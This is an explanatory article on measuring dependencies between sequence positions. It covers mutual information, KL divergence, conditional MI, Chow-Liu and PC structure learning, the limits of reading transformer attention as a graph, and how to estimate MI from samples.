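# Mutual information, KL divergence and attention as ways to find dependencies in sequences

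## What do dependence, adjacency and attention mean?

A sequence is an ordered run of symbols, such as the words of a sentence, the amino acids of a protein or the hourly readings of a sensor. Each place in the sequence is a position, and the symbol there is a token. The token at one position usually carries information about the tokens at others. For example, a singular subject early in a sentence makes a singular verb later on more likely. Statisticians call finding such links, when they are not given in advance, structure learning. It matters for sequence models because they have to use these links in some form to predict missing or future tokens well.

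People commonly look for dependencies either in the data or inside a trained transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. In the data, mutual information and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, both from information theory, measure how strongly the tokens at two positions depend on each other. A transformer moves information between positions using attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1, and a large weight can look like a link between two positions. Both methods produce a square table with one row and one column per position, but the entries mean different things.

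### A chain of three positions

A small example shows the differences. Three positions, X₁, X₂ and X₃, each hold a 0 or a 1. X₁ is the toss of a fair coin. X₂ copies X₁, with a 10% chance of a flip, and X₃ copies X₂ in the same way. The sequence 000 has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405, and 010, which needs two flips, has probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005.

X₁ affects X₃ only through X₂. X₁ and X₃ still agree 82% of the time, either because no flip happened (probability 0.81) or because two flips cancelled (0.01). Someone who looked only at X₁ and X₃ would correctly conclude that they depend on each other, but might also think that one copies the other directly.

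### Divergence and mutual information

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, P, is from another, Q, over the same outcomes:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each outcome is under P than under Q. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* give a two-line proof that the divergence is never negative and is zero only when P and Q are identical. The sum equals the average, under Q, of φ(P(x)/Q(x)), where φ(t) = t log t. Since φ is strictly convex, Jensen's inequality implies that this average is at least φ of the average of P(x)/Q(x) under Q, with equality only when the ratio is constant. The ratio's average is 1 and φ(1) = 0, so the divergence is at least 0, and it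 equals 0 only when P and Q are identical.

KL divergence is not symmetric. If P is a 90/10 coin and Q is a fair one, D(P‖Q) is 0.531 bits and D(Q‖P) is 0.737 bits.

The proof does not depend on the logarithm. Any convex function f with f(1) = 0 defines an f-divergence, the average under Q of f(P(x)/Q(x)). Setting f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence, and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. The chi-squared divergence will matter later because Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, found it in the training gradient of a simplified transformer.

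The mutual information (MI) of two positions is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the product of their separate distributions, which is the joint distribution they would have if they were independent.

$$I(X_i;X_j)=D\big(P(X_i,X_j)\,\|\,P(X_i)P(X_j)\big)$$

Mutual information is zero exactly when the positions are independent. It is symmetric in i and j, although KL divergence is not symmetric in its two arguments. For neighbours in the chain, the pairs 00 and 11 each have probability 0.45 and the pairs 01 and 10 each have 0.05, whereas under independence all four would have 0.25. Their mutual information is 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2 = 0.531 bits. The two ends of the chain agree 82% of the time, which gives 0.320 bits. Using chi-squared instead of KL gives 0.64 for neighbours and 0.41 for the ends, so the ranking is the same.

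The logarithm inside that sum has a name of its own. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the log ratio for one particular pair of values,

$$\mathrm{pmi}(x;y)=\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}=\log_2\frac{p(x\mid y)}{p(x)},$$

and MI is its average. In the chain, a pair of neighbours that agree has a PMI of +0.848 bits and a pair that disagree has −2.322. PMI can thus be negative where MI cannot. Linguists have long used it to score how strongly two words go together. Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, point out a limitation: the PMI of two words takes no account of the rest of the sentence. "Crows" and "retreated" get the same score whether the crows retreated or a mongoose pursued by crows did. Their remedy is to make both probabilities conditional on the surrounding words.

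MI and KL often appear as two rival criteria for finding dependencies. One line of algebra shows how close they are. The joint probability P(xᵢ, xⱼ) equals P(xⱼ)P(xᵢ | xⱼ). Put that into the definition of MI, and P(xⱼ) cancels inside the logarithm and moves out in front as a weight:

$$I(X_i;X_j)=\sum_{x_j}P(x_j)\sum_{x_i}P(x_i\mid x_j)\log_2\frac{P(x_i\mid x_j)}{P(x_i)}=\mathbb{E}_{x_j}\Big[D\big(P(X_i\mid X_j=x_j)\,\|\,P(X_i)\big)\Big]$$

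So the MI between positions i and j is the KL divergence between the prediction for i made with j and the prediction made without it, averaged over the values of j. In the chain, the prediction for X₂ is 50/50 without X₁, 90/10 given X₁ = 0, and 10/90 given X₁ = 1. The KL divergence from the 50/50 prediction is 0.531 bits in both cases, so the average is also 0.531 bits, the same MI already computed from the joint table.

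The identity requires the informed prediction to come first in the divergence. In the other order, the chain would give 0.737 bits, which is not the mutual information. The identity also holds only on average. The chain doesn't show this because its symmetry makes the divergence the same for every observation. For example, let U and V be two fair coins, and let W be 1 if either of them is 1. Without knowing V, the probability that W = 1 is 75%. Learning that V = 0 lowers it to 50%, a divergence of 0.208 bits, while learning that V = 1 raises it to 100%, a divergence of 0.415 bits. The MI is the average of the two, 0.311 bits. Changing one token in one sentence and recording how far the prediction moves measures only one term of such an average.

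Conditional mutual information asks how much dependence between two positions is left once one knows some others, Z:

$$I(X_i;X_j\mid Z)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[I(X_i;X_j\mid Z=z)\big]$$

Conditional mutual information is likewise the average divergence between the prediction for i from j and Z together and the prediction from Z alone. In the chain, suppose X₂ = 0. Then X₁ and X₃ are each 0 with probability 0.9, and both are 0 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The mutual information between X₁ and X₃ given X₂ is 0 bits.

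The neighbours keep some of theirs. The chain rule for information allows one to count what X₂ and X₃ jointly reveal about X₁ in either order:

$$I(X_1;X_2)+I(X_1;X_3\mid X_2)=I(X_1;X_3)+I(X_1;X_2\mid X_3)$$

The left side is 0.531 + 0 bits. On the right, I(X₁;X₃) is 0.320 bits, so I(X₁;X₂ | X₃) must be 0.211 bits. The same equation proves the data processing inequality, under which a later variable in a chain can never carry more information about the first variable than an earlier one does.

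Conditioning can raise mutual information as well as lower it. Suppose the first two positions in a sequence are independent fair coin flips, and the third records whether they differ. Each flip alone has no mutual information with the third position, because the other flip differs from it half the time, whichever way it lands. Given the other flip, each flip determines the third position, so the conditional mutual information is 1 bit.

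### Two kinds of graph

A graph can show which dependencies between variables are direct. *Structure Learning in Graphical Modeling* (Drton and Maathuis, 2016) reviews the two kinds of graph relevant here, undirected and directed. In both, a missing link between two variables means that they are independent given some set of the other variables.

A directed acyclic graph (DAG) has one-way links and no loops. The positions with arrows into i are the parents of i. Given its parents, each position is independent of all other positions except its descendants. The joint probability is therefore the product of each position's probability given its parents. For the chain, the graph is 1 → 2 → 3 and the product is P(x₁)P(x₂ | x₁)P(x₃ | x₂), which matches how the data were generated.

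A Markov random field (MRF) has undirected links. If positions i and j are not linked, they are independent given all the other positions. The chain's graph is 1 – 2 – 3, with no link between 1 and 3 because their mutual information given 2 is zero. When every combination of values has positive probability, as all eight do here, Drton and Maathuis note that this rule is equivalent to saying that each position is independent of all the rest given its neighbours. The best possible guess at a hidden token then needs only the tokens linked to it.

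| Pair | MI | MI given the remaining position | Link in the DAG | Link in the MRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂ | 0.531 bits | 0.211 bits | 1 → 2 | yes |
| X₂, X₃ | 0.531 bits | 0.211 bits | 2 → 3 | yes |
| X₁, X₃ | 0.320 bits | 0 bits | none | none |

An adjacency matrix stores a graph as a table of zeros and ones. With the convention that row i lists the sources of position i, the two graphs of the chain are

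$$A_{\text{DAG}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_{\text{MRF}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the chain, they differ only in direction, which the probabilities cannot determine. A chain that ran from X₃ back to X₁, or one in which X₂ came first and both ends copied it, would produce exactly the same eight probabilities. The usual solution for sequences is to assume that links point forward, and Nichani and colleagues build that assumption into their task.

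The DAG for the two-coin record has two arrows, one from each coin into the record, but the MRF has three links. The third link joins the coins, which are independent but become dependent once we know whether they differ. Two variables can therefore be adjacent in an MRF simply because they are parents of the same child.

The record also shows why methods that start from dependence must assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the graph and none from an exact cancellation. Each coin is a parent of the record but has zero mutual information with it. This cancellation is fragile. If one fair coin is replaced by a coin that lands on 1 only 10% of the time, the other coin and the record share 0.531 bits. This is the same as the copying step of the chain, with the biased coin deciding whether the copy is flipped.

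### The attention map

Inside a transformer every position i carries a vector hᵢ, its current representation. An attention head multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to make a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It compares the query of position i with the key of every position j by a dot product, turns the resulting scores into shares, and uses the shares to average the values:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)},\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

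The step with the exponentials is the softmax. The attention weight αᵢⱼ is the share that position i gives to position j, usually described as how much i attends to j. The number d is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that length. *C²DLM* (2025) credits this scaled form to the 2017 paper by Vaswani and colleagues that introduced the transformer. Suppose position 3 of the chain has scaled scores of 0, 3 and 0 for positions 1, 2 and 3. The exponentials are 1, 20.1 and 1, so the weights are about 0.05, 0.91 and 0.05.

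A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. It joins their outputs, adds the result to hᵢ, and passes each position separately through a small feed-forward network. Only the attention step carries information from one position to another, which is largely why people read it as a graph. Joshi (2025) shows in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* that a transformer layer performs the same update as a graph neural network, a model that passes messages along the links of a graph, when the graph links every token to every other. The attention weights set how much each message counts. *From Self-Attention to Connection Laplacian* (2026) describes row i as a probability distribution over the sources from which position i takes its information.

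An attention matrix is a table of non-negative numbers with sources along each row, so it looks much like a weighted adjacency matrix. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025) goes further and describes the transformer as learning to put high attention from i to j "exactly when" the graph should have a strong link from j to i. This is a claim about the result of training, and the attention formula doesn't guarantee it. It did hold in at least one controlled case. Nichani and colleagues generated sequences from a hidden graph in which no position had more than one parent, and the first attention layer of their simplified transformer converged to the graph's adjacency matrix.

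Even in good conditions, attention matches the chain's adjacency matrices only imperfectly. Position 1 has no parents, so its row in the DAG matrix is all zeros, but an attention row must sum to 1. In a model with a causal mask, which blocks attention to later positions, position 1 must put all its weight on itself. Position 2 has two neighbours in the MRF, and a single head can only split one unit of weight between them. Softmax also never returns an exact zero, so we have to choose a threshold below which a weight counts as no link. The weights also depend on the tokens, so a head may produce different maps for 000 and 010 even though the same graph underlies both sequences.

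Conventions can also make attention weights easy to misread. In a model that predicts the next token, the output at position 2 predicts position 3, so the link 2 → 3 may appear as position 2 attending to itself. It may also not appear at all, because the layer adds hᵢ back in anyway. Papers also differ on the direction of a link. Most read αᵢⱼ as a link from j to i, because information flows that way. *InfluenceField* (2026), which builds a graph for world models from attention, reads the same entry, with i as the query, as the influence of i on j.

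### Four things that "linked" can mean

A claim that two positions in a sequence are linked may be about the data, the process that made the data, a model's computation, or one coefficient in that computation.

Dependence is a property of a probability distribution, and MI measures it. A direct link is a property of the process that produced the data. The ends of the chain are dependent, with an MI of 0.320 bits, but have no direct link. Conditional mutual information distinguishes the two in the chain, but only because the chain has no hidden variables and its probabilities are known exactly. Results from real data can be less accurate. Drton and Maathuis estimated a conditional-independence graph for 87 genes of the bacterium *E. coli* from 804 samples of gene activity. Of its 352 links, 24 matched one of the 124 pairs that biologists already knew to interact. A random choice of 352 links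 would match at least that many about once in 6,700 tries, so the signal is real, but the graph misses most of the known interactions.

In language, a "true link" is ambiguous, because words can be linked by grammar as well as by how probable they are together. Hoover and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence about ravens that fly out of their nests. When they replace the ravens with pigs, the subject keeps the same grammatical relation to the verb, but the pairing is much less probable.

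Influence inside a model is a property of the trained network. A token or internal state has influence if changing it changes the output, and this depends on the model's other inputs. A perfect predictor of X₃ that is given X₂ = 0 predicts 90/10 whatever the value of X₁, so X₁ has no influence on it. If X₂ is hidden from the same model, on the same data, changing X₁ from 0 to 1 changes the prediction from 82/18 to 18/82.

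An attention weight is one coefficient in one head of one layer. Through that head, position j contributes αᵢⱼvⱼ to position i, so a large weight on a tiny value vector has little effect. A position that receives no weight in one layer can still have an influence through another position. In a two-layer model, position 3 may attend only to position 2 in the upper layer and still receive information about position 1, if position 2 received it in the layer below. For this reason, *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) draws its graph of influence with a separate node for every position at every layer and a weighted link wherever one state contributes to another. An attention map has only one node per position, so it cannot show this indirect route.

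*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) measured how much attention weight and influence can differ in a transformer trained on a number-theory task, where whole numbers label the input positions. Positions 11 and 13 received the most attention across the layers, but position 31 had the most influence under activation patching, which replaces an internal state and records the change in the output. In the head compared with the patching results, position 31 had a weight below 0.01. Position 11 was not among the ten most influential positions. The attention map did correctly show a coarser pattern, that prime-numbered positions matter. Depth seems to explain part of the difference between weight and influence. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) found that attention gave fairly accurate graphs of the data in one-layer transformers but revealed little about the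 structure in deep ones, as one would expect if every extra layer mixes the positions further.

*DAPD* (2026), a decoding method for language models that fill in several masked words at once, treats negligible attention between two positions as a sign that they are conditionally independent. Its justification is that the model places little weight on one position when it predicts the other. This inference assumes that a small weight means little influence by any route, that little influence means independence in the model's own predictions, and that those predictions match the data. The toy experiment in *DAPD* tested all three assumptions together on an MRF made of four triangles, with attention averaged over all heads in the top two of eight layers. The weights separated linked pairs from unlinked ones, which is good evidence for that setting but doesn't show which assumption would fail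 first in another.

*InfluenceField* starts from the opposite assumption, that its attention weights have no causal meaning by themselves. They can acquire it only through training on interventions, where something in the scene has been deliberately changed.

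## When does mutual information pick out the true edges of a graph?

Two positions can have positive mutual information (MI) without being directly linked. In the three-position chain, for example, the two ends share 0.320 bits although no edge joins them. To identify the edges from MI, we therefore have to assume something about the graph. It is enough to assume that every position has at most one parent and that the parent always comes earlier in a known order. The parent of a position is then the earlier position with which it has the highest MI.

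### One parent and a known order

Let p be the parent of position i, and let j be any other earlier position. Links only point forward, so j cannot be a descendant of i. Given its parent, a position is independent of everything except its descendants, which means that I(Xᵢ;Xⱼ | Xₚ) = 0. The chain rule then gives

$$I(X_i;X_p)+I(X_i;X_j\mid X_p)=I(X_i;X_j)+I(X_i;X_p\mid X_j)$$

The second term on the left is zero, which leaves

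$$I(X_i;X_p)-I(X_i;X_j)=I(X_i;X_p\mid X_j)\ge 0.$$

This is the data processing inequality, and it also gives the size of the gap. The MI between i and the parent p exceeds the MI between i and j by the information p adds about i once we know j. The two are equal only if p adds none, for example because p is an exact copy of j.

A position without a parent is independent of all earlier positions, so its MI with each of them is zero. Nichani and colleagues use this fact in an algorithm that computes the MI between each position and every earlier one. If all the values are zero, the position has no parent. Otherwise, the algorithm links it to the earlier position with the largest value. Gradient descent on their simplified transformer turns out to work in a similar way. The algorithm also works if mutual information is defined with another f-divergence instead of KL, because the data processing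 inequality holds for all f-divergences, although the proof by the chain rule works only for KL.

Suppose we add to the chain a fourth position that copies X₃ with a 30% chance of a flip. When two fair bits differ with probability e, their MI is 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits, which gives the following values.

| Pair | Chance that they differ | MI | True link |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂ | 10% | 0.531 bits | yes |
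| X₂, X₃ | 10% | 0.531 bits | yes |
| X₁, X₃ | 18% | 0.320 bits | no |
| X₃, X₄ | 30% | 0.119 bits | yes |
| X₂, X₄ | 34% | 0.075 bits | no |
| X₁, X₄ | 37.2% | 0.048 bits | no |

The algorithm gets every parent right. Position 3 has a higher MI with position 2 than with position 1, and position 4 has its highest MI with position 3, even though that value is low.

For the same numbers, no single threshold for the whole table separates the true links from the false ones. A threshold of 0.2 bits keeps the false link between X₁ and X₃ and drops the true one between X₃ and X₄, and any threshold low enough to keep the true link also keeps the false one. The data processing inequality only compares candidate parents of the same child, so it doesn't imply that every true link is stronger than every indirect dependence.

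### The Chow-Liu algorithm

Without a known order, we can no longer restrict the search to earlier positions. In 1968, Chow and Liu, in *Approximating Discrete Probability Distributions with Dependence Trees*, showed that pairwise MI is still enough if the graph is a tree, meaning that its links join all the positions without forming a loop. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the MI of every pair of positions.
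2. Sort the pairs from the highest MI to the lowest.
3. Go down the list and add each pair as a link, unless it would close a loop with links already chosen.
4. Stop when the links connect all n positions, which takes n − 1 links.

The result is the maximum-weight spanning tree, the tree with the largest total MI. Ten positions have 100 million possible trees (nⁿ⁻² for n positions), but the algorithm only has to sort 45 pairs. In the four-position chain, it first takes the two links with 0.531 bits of MI each. It then rejects the pair X₁, X₃, which would close a loop, and takes the link between X₃ and X₄. This recovers the true tree, which no MI threshold could do.

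To see why the heaviest tree is the right one, choose any tree T and any position as its root, and direct all links away from the root. The tree then defines an approximation of the true distribution P,

$$P_T(x)=\prod_i P(x_i\mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}),$$

where pa(i) is the parent of i and the root's factor is simply its own probability. The logarithm of each of the other factors splits into two parts:

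$$\log_2 P(x_i\mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(i)})=\log_2 P(x_i)+\log_2\frac{P(x_i,x_{\mathrm{pa}(i)})}{P(x_i)\,P(x_{\mathrm{pa}(i)})}$$

The last term is the PMI of a position and its parent, so its average is their MI. The average of the first term is −H(Xᵢ), where H is the entropy, the average of −log₂ P. Adding up over all positions gives the KL divergence between the truth and the approximation:

$$D(P\,\|\,P_T)=\sum_i H(X_i)-H(X_1,\dots,X_n)-\sum_{i\neq\text{root}} I(X_i;X_{\mathrm{pa}(i)})$$

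Only the last sum depends on the tree, so the tree with the largest total MI is the closest to the true distribution. If the data do come from a tree, that tree has a divergence of 0, and no other tree can have a larger total.

The same tree maximises likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the observed data. For a fixed tree, the best conditional probabilities are the observed frequencies, because any others would lower the average log-likelihood by a KL divergence. The average log-likelihood is then the total MI along the tree's edges, measured in the sample, minus the entropies of the separate positions. The entropies are the same for every tree, so only the total MI affects which tree is best. Chow and Liu add that, as the number of samples from a tree grows, their estimate converges to the true tree with probability one.

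They tried the method on digits that four department-store clerks had printed by hand, with each digit reduced to 96 binary measurements. A classifier that treated the measurements as independent misread 0.901% of the test digits. Making each measurement depend on the one before it lowered the error only to 0.829%, while the optimal trees lowered it to 0.417%. So the choice of links mattered a great deal. The lower error doesn't show that the links were real, since the algorithm returns the best tree whether or not the data come from one. Bhattacharyya, Price and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Optimal Learning of Tree-Structured Distributions by Chow-Liu*, note that finding the best graph is NP-hard without the restriction to trees, so no known efficient method always succeeds.

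The algorithm finds links but not their directions. The choice of root was arbitrary, because P(x₁)P(x₂ | x₁) and P(x₂)P(x₁ | x₂) are the same joint probability. Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are Markov equivalent, and no test of independence can distinguish them. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) explain in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* that equivalent graphs have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same v-structures, which are pairs of unlinked parents with a shared child. A tree with at most one parent per position has no v-structures, so the directions of all its links are undetermined until we know the root, which determines every one.

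### A common cause

Two positions can also depend on each other because something else influences both. Suppose a text has one of two equally likely topics, and each position copies the topic with a 10% chance of a flip. Any two positions then agree 82% of the time and share 0.320 bits, although neither influences the other. The ends of the chain have the same agreement rate and mutual information.

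If the topic is itself one of the positions, the Chow-Liu algorithm finds the true edges. Every other position shares 0.531 bits with the topic and only 0.320 bits with any other position, so the algorithm links them all to the topic. When the topic is hidden, all visible pairs have the same MI, so every tree is equally good, and every link in each tree is false. Knowing the order of the positions doesn't help, because each one after the first still appears to have a parent.

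*On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling* (Zhang and Hashimoto, 2021) models text with a hidden variable, such as a topic, that affects every token, and a few direct dependencies between tokens. With plain MI, all the tokens would look dependent on one another. The task that Nichani and colleagues study also has a hidden cause, because each sequence follows its own randomly drawn transition rule. Their algorithm avoids the problem by computing MI given that rule.

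### Exclusive-or

A true edge can also join two variables with zero MI. In the earlier example, the record of whether two fair coins differ (their exclusive-or) shares 0 bits with each coin, but 1 bit once we know the other coin. The algorithm for a known order would give the record no parents, and the Chow-Liu algorithm could not rank the possible edges because every pair has zero MI.

The problem remains when there is noise. In *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020) randomly flip the recorded value some of the time, and each parent still has no mutual information with the child. They also show that it is impossible to tell from the data which of the three variables is the child. Without noise, this is because each variable is the exclusive-or of the other two.

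Testing candidate parents two at a time still misses dependencies that appear only when three or more are considered together. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski, 2026) gives an example in which a child has three fair coins as parents. With probability 0.9, the child correctly records whether the number of ones among them is odd. It is independent of each coin and each pair of coins, but shares 0.531 bits with all three together. Lee and colleagues propose an algorithm that tests each pair of variables together with up to k others, and k = 2 is enough for this case. The user must choose k in advance, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly with k.

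### Conditioning on everything else

A natural fix for these failures is to measure the MI between two positions given all the others. In the four-position chain, this gives 0.211, 0.184 and 0.044 bits for the three true links, and exactly 0 for the other three pairs. A threshold just above zero now separates the true links from the other pairs, at least when we know the probabilities exactly. For the exclusive-or, each true link gets 1 bit.

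In *Tensor Network Moral Graph Recovery of Discrete Probability Distributions*, Troyano Olivas, Fung and colleagues (2026) prove which links this criterion finds when the data come from a DAG. The proof uses d-separation, a rule for when a path through the graph can carry dependence. A collider is a position on the path where two arrows meet head to head. It blocks the path unless we condition on it or on one of its descendants. Conditioning on a position that is not a collider blocks the path.

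If we condition on every position except i and j, a path between them is open only if every position along it, other than i and j, is a collider. Two neighbouring positions on a path cannot both be colliders, because the link between them would have to point both ways. An open path is therefore either a direct link between i and j or a path through a single collider, which is their shared child. The conditional MI is zero for pairs with neither a direct link nor a shared child, and under faithfulness it is positive for all other pairs.

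The criterion thus recovers the DAG's MRF, or moral graph, which includes an extra link between any two parents that share a child. In the earlier example of two fair coins, U and V, where W is 1 if either coin is 1, the false link between U and V scores 0.189 bits. In the exclusive-or example, the false link between the parents scores a full bit, the same as each true link, so no threshold can separate the false link from the true ones.

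Knowing the order removes this problem. For each position i and each earlier position j, we can condition on just the other positions before i, which leaves out any child they might share. If j is not a parent of i, the conditioning set contains all of i's parents, and the conditional MI is zero. If j is a parent, the conditional MI is positive, provided that j actually affects i and that every combination of earlier values can occur. This gives the right answer for the exclusive-or, with 0 bits between the coins and 1 bit between each coin and the record. The method also doesn't need faithfulness. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, make the same point for a linear network of three variables, where knowing the order reduces the task to testing whether each link's weight is zero.

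Both versions fail when some positions determine others. Let X₂ be an exact copy of X₁, and let X₃ copy X₂ with a 10% chance of a flip. X₃ shares 0.531 bits with each of them. But once we know either X₁ or X₂, the other adds nothing about X₃, so both conditional MIs are zero and X₃ gets no links. Plain MI does better, because the Chow-Liu algorithm at least attaches X₃ to X₁ or X₂. *A survey on independence-based Markov networks learning* (2011) explains the condition this example violates, the intersection axiom. Building a graph from conditional independences relies on this axiom, which can fail when some combinations of values are impossible.

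Near-copies cause a milder version of the same problem. If X₂ differs from X₁ 1% of the time, the true link between X₂ and X₃ gets 0.025 bits instead of zero. The criterion is then correct in theory, but the link is easy to miss in a finite sample.

A hidden common cause also remains a problem, because we can't condition on a variable we haven't observed. But the other positions may reveal it. In the example of the hidden topic, two positions share 0.320 bits on their own, 0.091 bits given one other position, and 0.025 bits given three others. Zhang and Hashimoto prove that, in general, leaving out the hidden variable raises the conditional MI by at most twice the entropy that the variable still has once we know the other tokens. This bound is quite loose in the example, where it allows 0.275 bits with three other positions, but it explains why a topic that is obvious from the rest of a long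 text should do little harm. A hidden cause that affects only two tokens could do much more harm, because the rest of the text may reveal little about it.

### Faithfulness and the PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link as soon as it finds a set of other variables that makes the pair independent. It tries the empty set first, then single variables, then larger sets, rather than conditioning on everything at once. In the four-position chain, no pair is independent without conditioning, but conditioning on one middle position makes each non-adjacent pair independent, so only the true links remain.

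PC can also find the directions of some edges. With U, V and W, it removes the link between the coins U and V because they are independent without any conditioning. If W were their common cause or lay between them in a chain, the coins would be dependent until we conditioned on W. Both arrows must therefore point into W, so PC recovers the whole DAG without the extra link between the parents.

The PC algorithm relies on faithfulness to find the true edges, meaning it assumes that the variables have no independences beyond those the graph implies. This assumption fails when one variable is the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits. The true graph has two edges, one from each bit to the exclusive-or. But every pair of variables is independent, so PC removes all the edges at its first step. Testing each pair conditional on all other variables instead keeps all three possible edges.

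Faithfulness can also fail because two paths cancel. Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, give the example of opening a window in a room with a thermostat. The cold air lowers the temperature and the heating raises it, and if the two effects match exactly, the window and the temperature are independent. Some cancellations cannot be detected from the data. Marx and colleagues describe a case in which birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly but lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a risk. If the effects cancel, the independences are the same as if pills and thrombosis were unrelated causes of pregnancy, and PC would return that incorrect graph.

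How much this matters depends partly on how exact the cancellation has to be. Boeken and colleagues prove that exact failures of faithfulness are atypical. An arbitrarily small change can make an unfaithful distribution faithful, and a faithful distribution stays faithful under small enough changes. But real systems may be designed so that effects cancel, as a thermostat is, so their parameters needn't behave like random draws.

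Near-failures are common even with random parameters. Uhler and colleagues generated random linear networks of ten variables with about two neighbours each and examined their partial correlations, the correlations that remain after controlling for other variables. In about 90% of the networks, at least one partial correlation that should have been clearly non-zero was below 0.01, and in about 70% at least one was below 0.001. PC has to distinguish such values from zero, which takes a very large sample. Making every link strong greatly reduced the problem in trees but hardly helped in graphs with many loops, where strong paths can still cancel.

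## How is dependence between positions estimated from data or from a trained model?

The mutual information values given so far came from known probabilities. With real sequences, we must estimate them, either by counting symbols in many sequences or by using the predictions of a trained model. Counting works for pairs of positions with few symbol types, but it fails when we condition on the rest of a sentence, because almost every sentence occurs only once.

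### Counting pairs

The plug-in estimate of MI replaces every probability in the definition with a frequency from a sample. On average, this estimate is too high. If one position has a symbol types, the other has b, and the sample contains N independent pairs, the excess in nats is about

$$\frac{(a-1)(b-1)}{2N}.$$

A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives this formula from an older result about entropy. Chance makes some symbols too common in a sample and others too rare, so the sample looks more uneven than the true distribution. Its entropy therefore comes out too low, by about (k − 1)/(2N) for k types. MI equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), and the pair has ab types, so the total error is

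$$-\frac{a-1}{2N}-\frac{b-1}{2N}+\frac{ab-1}{2N}=\frac{(a-1)(b-1)}{2N}.$$

If two independent positions have 100 types each, the plug-in estimate of their mutual information from 100,000 pairs will be about 99 × 99 / 200,000 = 0.049 nats (0.071 bits), although the true value is zero. This error is larger than the 0.048 bits that the ends of the four-position chain share. For two binary positions and the same number of pairs, the excess is only 0.000005 nats.

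The simplest remedy is to subtract the expected excess, which is a constant and so adds no noise to the estimate. The correction matters most when we compare pairs with different numbers of types, as the Chow-Liu algorithm may have to. Without it, two independent positions with 100 types each could rank above two weakly dependent binary positions. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) starts from the same correction, and *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) applies it to token pairs counted in a large web corpus.

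The formula becomes unreliable when most possible pairs never occur in the sample. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion possible pairs. Even with a billion observed pairs, the correction would be 1.25 nats, which could easily exceed the dependence we want to measure.

### Telling dependence from chance

Even after correction, the estimate for independent positions is rarely exactly zero, so we need to know how much it varies by chance. When two positions are independent, 2N times the plug-in estimate in nats approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (a − 1)(b − 1) degrees of freedom. *Estimating the Directed Information and Testing for Causality* (2015) shows that this also holds for neighbouring symbols in a single long Markov chain, where each pair overlaps the next. In the example with 100 types, the plug-in estimate expected from chance is 0.049 nats, with a standard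 deviation of 0.0007, so even an estimate of 0.053 would be strong evidence of dependence.

With small samples, this approximation can fail, and a permutation test is safer. *fastMI* (2022) describes the usual version:

1. Estimate the MI from the real pairs.
2. Shuffle the values of one position among the sequences, which breaks any link between the two positions.
3. Estimate the MI again.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times and count how often the result is at least as large as the real estimate.

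If fewer than 5% of the shuffled estimates are at least as high as the real one, the dependence is significant at the 5% level. Shuffling doesn't change how often each symbol occurs, so the shuffled estimates have the same kind of upward bias that the real estimate would have if the positions were independent.

*Exact Comparison of Explanatory Strength of Two Dependent Predictors* (2026) tests whether one of two variables shares more information with a third, much like choosing between two candidate parents. With at most 100 samples and many empty cells, a standard large-sample test found a difference where none existed in 10–18% of cases instead of the intended 5%. A bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement, tended to lose rare categories and was too conservative, with an error rate as low as 1.4%. A permutation test had an error rate of 5% throughout.

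Testing many pairs of positions requires a stricter significance threshold. A sequence of 100 positions has 4,950 pairs, so a 5% level would produce about 250 false links even if all positions were independent. The shuffle test also treats observations as independent draws, so it will overstate the evidence if many of them come from the same document.

### Large amounts of information

Very large MI values are difficult to establish from samples by any method. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) considers methods that compute a lower bound on the MI from N samples and are right at least 99% of the time, whatever the true distribution. It proves that such a bound will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats, which is about 28 nats for 100,000 samples.

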